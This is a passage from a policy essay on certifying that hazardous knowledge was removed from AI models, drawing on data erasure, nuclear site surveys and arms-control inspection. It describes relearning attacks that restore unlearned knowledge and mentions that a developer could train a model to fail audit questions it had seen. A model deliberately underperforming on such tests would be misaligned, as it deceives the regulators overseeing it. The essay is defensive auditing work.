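Erasing one customer's records from a shared drive is much easier if they were always stored in a separate, encrypted area. Filtering and reserved weights rely on the same kind of preparation. The developer decides before training where the material may go, so nobody has to search for it afterwards.

The comparison breaks down because training doesn't separate knowledge as cleanly as a drive separates files. Some of the knowledge ends up in the shared weights, and a model may infer some of the rest. A developer that starts separating knowledge late has the same problem as a clinic that turns on encryption after a year of storing unencrypted records.

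In a usable version, the developer would record which material it excluded or confined, commit to that record before training, and then test the finished model. If it used reserved weights, the same training run would produce one version with the dangerous knowledge and one without, so the developer would also have to account for the complete version. Shilov and colleagues see having both as an advantage, since trusted researchers could use the complete version, but the developer would also have to guard or destroy it.

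### Giving the attacker a budget

The motivated-intruder test carries over well. For example, a certificate could state that a tester with 24,000 specialist documents, two H200 chips and 17 hours failed to raise the model's score above a specified limit.

A certificate that knowledge has been removed should specify which kinds of attack the tester tried. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three: supplying helpful context in the prompt, retraining the model on material like the forgotten data, and retraining it on different but related material. A model might resist one of these attacks but not another. Testers should also try several learning rates when retraining and report the most successful attack, as Lee and colleagues did.

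The tester's budget should match how people will use the model. If it runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders may only be able to write prompts, though a thief or an employee could do more. If the developer publishes the weights, the tester has to assume that someone will retrain the model, and $136 of computing is far too small a budget for a determined group. O'Brien and colleagues also say that a stronger attack might succeed where theirs failed.

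### A comparison model, but no sampling grid

The presumption that a nuclear site is contaminated carries over easily to AI models. If a regulator presumes that a model still has the knowledge its developer tried to remove, a developer that runs only a few weak attacks has not shown that the knowledge is gone.

A similar model that never trained on the material is a useful equivalent of the reference area. It would still get some questions right, just as clean concrete gives off some radiation. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on the WMDP biology test scores 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

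A comparison model also provides a baseline for relearning speed. Suppose a rule requires an altered model to take at least 90% as many steps to relearn the material as the comparison model. If the comparison is the model trained with Shilov and colleagues' stricter filter, the model with reserved weights passes at 100% and the RMU model fails at 14%. The regulator also has to check that the altered model still works, because a badly damaged model could pass. If the comparison model was secretly trained on the material, every other model will appear to retain less of it than it does.

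The main difficulty is that training a full-sized comparison model may cost as much as training the original, and a developer that had one could release it instead. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical test that doesn't require one. Testing the removal method on smaller pairs of models is more practical, much as a buyer of many identical drives might take a few apart. This relies on the substantial assumption that the results hold at full size, which the developer would have to show.

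The survey's sampling grid doesn't transfer, because nobody knows how to space questions across a subject the way a surveyor spaces points across a lawn. A model might fail 1,000 questions about viruses and still be able to answer one about a technique the examiners overlooked. Testing a random sample of questions from a bank shows how the model would do on the rest of the bank, but not on knowledge the bank leaves out.

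### A pass or fail on secret weights

The developer wants to keep its weights secret. The inspector wants to keep her questions secret because some may be dangerous in themselves, and because the developer could train its model to fail any questions it had seen.

An information barrier might work well for checking that knowledge has been removed. In a hypothetical version, the developer commits to a hash of the weights and the inspector commits to her questions. A sealed computer loads the weights and questions, runs an agreed relearning attack, tests the model with the questions and shows only a green or red light. Both sides then watch someone destroy the computer's storage, because the attack may have restored the model's dangerous knowledge.

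Testing a model is easier in some ways than testing a warhead. The hash shows that the tested file is the one the developer plans to use, although any later change to the weights requires a new test. Both sides can also test the equipment on public models to confirm that an unfiltered one gets a red light. A warhead inspector can't easily watch a fake fail, because the failure could reveal part of the design.

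The old disagreement over who supplies the equipment remains, and a relearning attack needs far more complicated hardware than a plutonium test. Repeated tests with different thresholds could also reveal how capable the model is, so the two sides would have to agree on a limit.

### Reopening the case when attacks improve

A certificate based on today's attacks will become outdated, so it needs a reopener, a clause that allows it to be reconsidered when new information appears. The developer could agree in advance to retest, repair or withdraw the model if someone restores the knowledge within the stated budget. It could also retest whenever researchers publish a stronger attack. The five-year gap allowed between Superfund reviews would be far too long.

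This works if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off. If it has published the weights, it can stop offering downloads and change its next model, but it can't fix the copies other people already have. A regulator should therefore require stronger evidence before publication, just as a nuclear site should be surveyed carefully before release because the scope for reopening it later is limited.

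The table includes the methods for deleting a whole model as well as those for a model that the developer keeps.

| Mechanism | Target | Does it transfer? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping or destroying storage | Copies | Yes, for a whole model | Somebody has listed every device that held the weights |
| Cryptographic erase | Copies | Yes, for a whole model | The developer encrypted the weights from the start and controls every key and decrypted copy |
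| Witnessed destruction | Copies | Partly | Custody records begin when the developer first saves the weights |
| Tracking scarce materials, here AI chips | Capability | Partly | Inspectors know where nearly all the relevant chips are |
| Separating material in advance | Capability | Yes, in tests on fairly small models | The developer identifies most of the material before training |
| Looking under the redaction | Capability | Yes | Testers retrain the model as well as questioning it |
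| Motivated intruder | Capability and information | Yes | The certificate states the attacker's data, hardware, time and access |
| Presumption of contamination | Capability | Yes | The regulator can refuse approval when the evidence is weak |
| Reference area | Capability | Partly | Somebody can afford a comparable model that never saw the material |
| Sampling grid | Capability | No | It would need a map of everything the model could know |
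| Information barrier | Capability | Possibly | Both sides trust the computer and agree on the attack |
| Cryptographic proof of a procedure | Information from chosen data | Only for tiny models so far | Proofs become much cheaper, and a separate test shows that the procedure works |
| Reopener | Capability and information | Partly | The developer still controls the weights |
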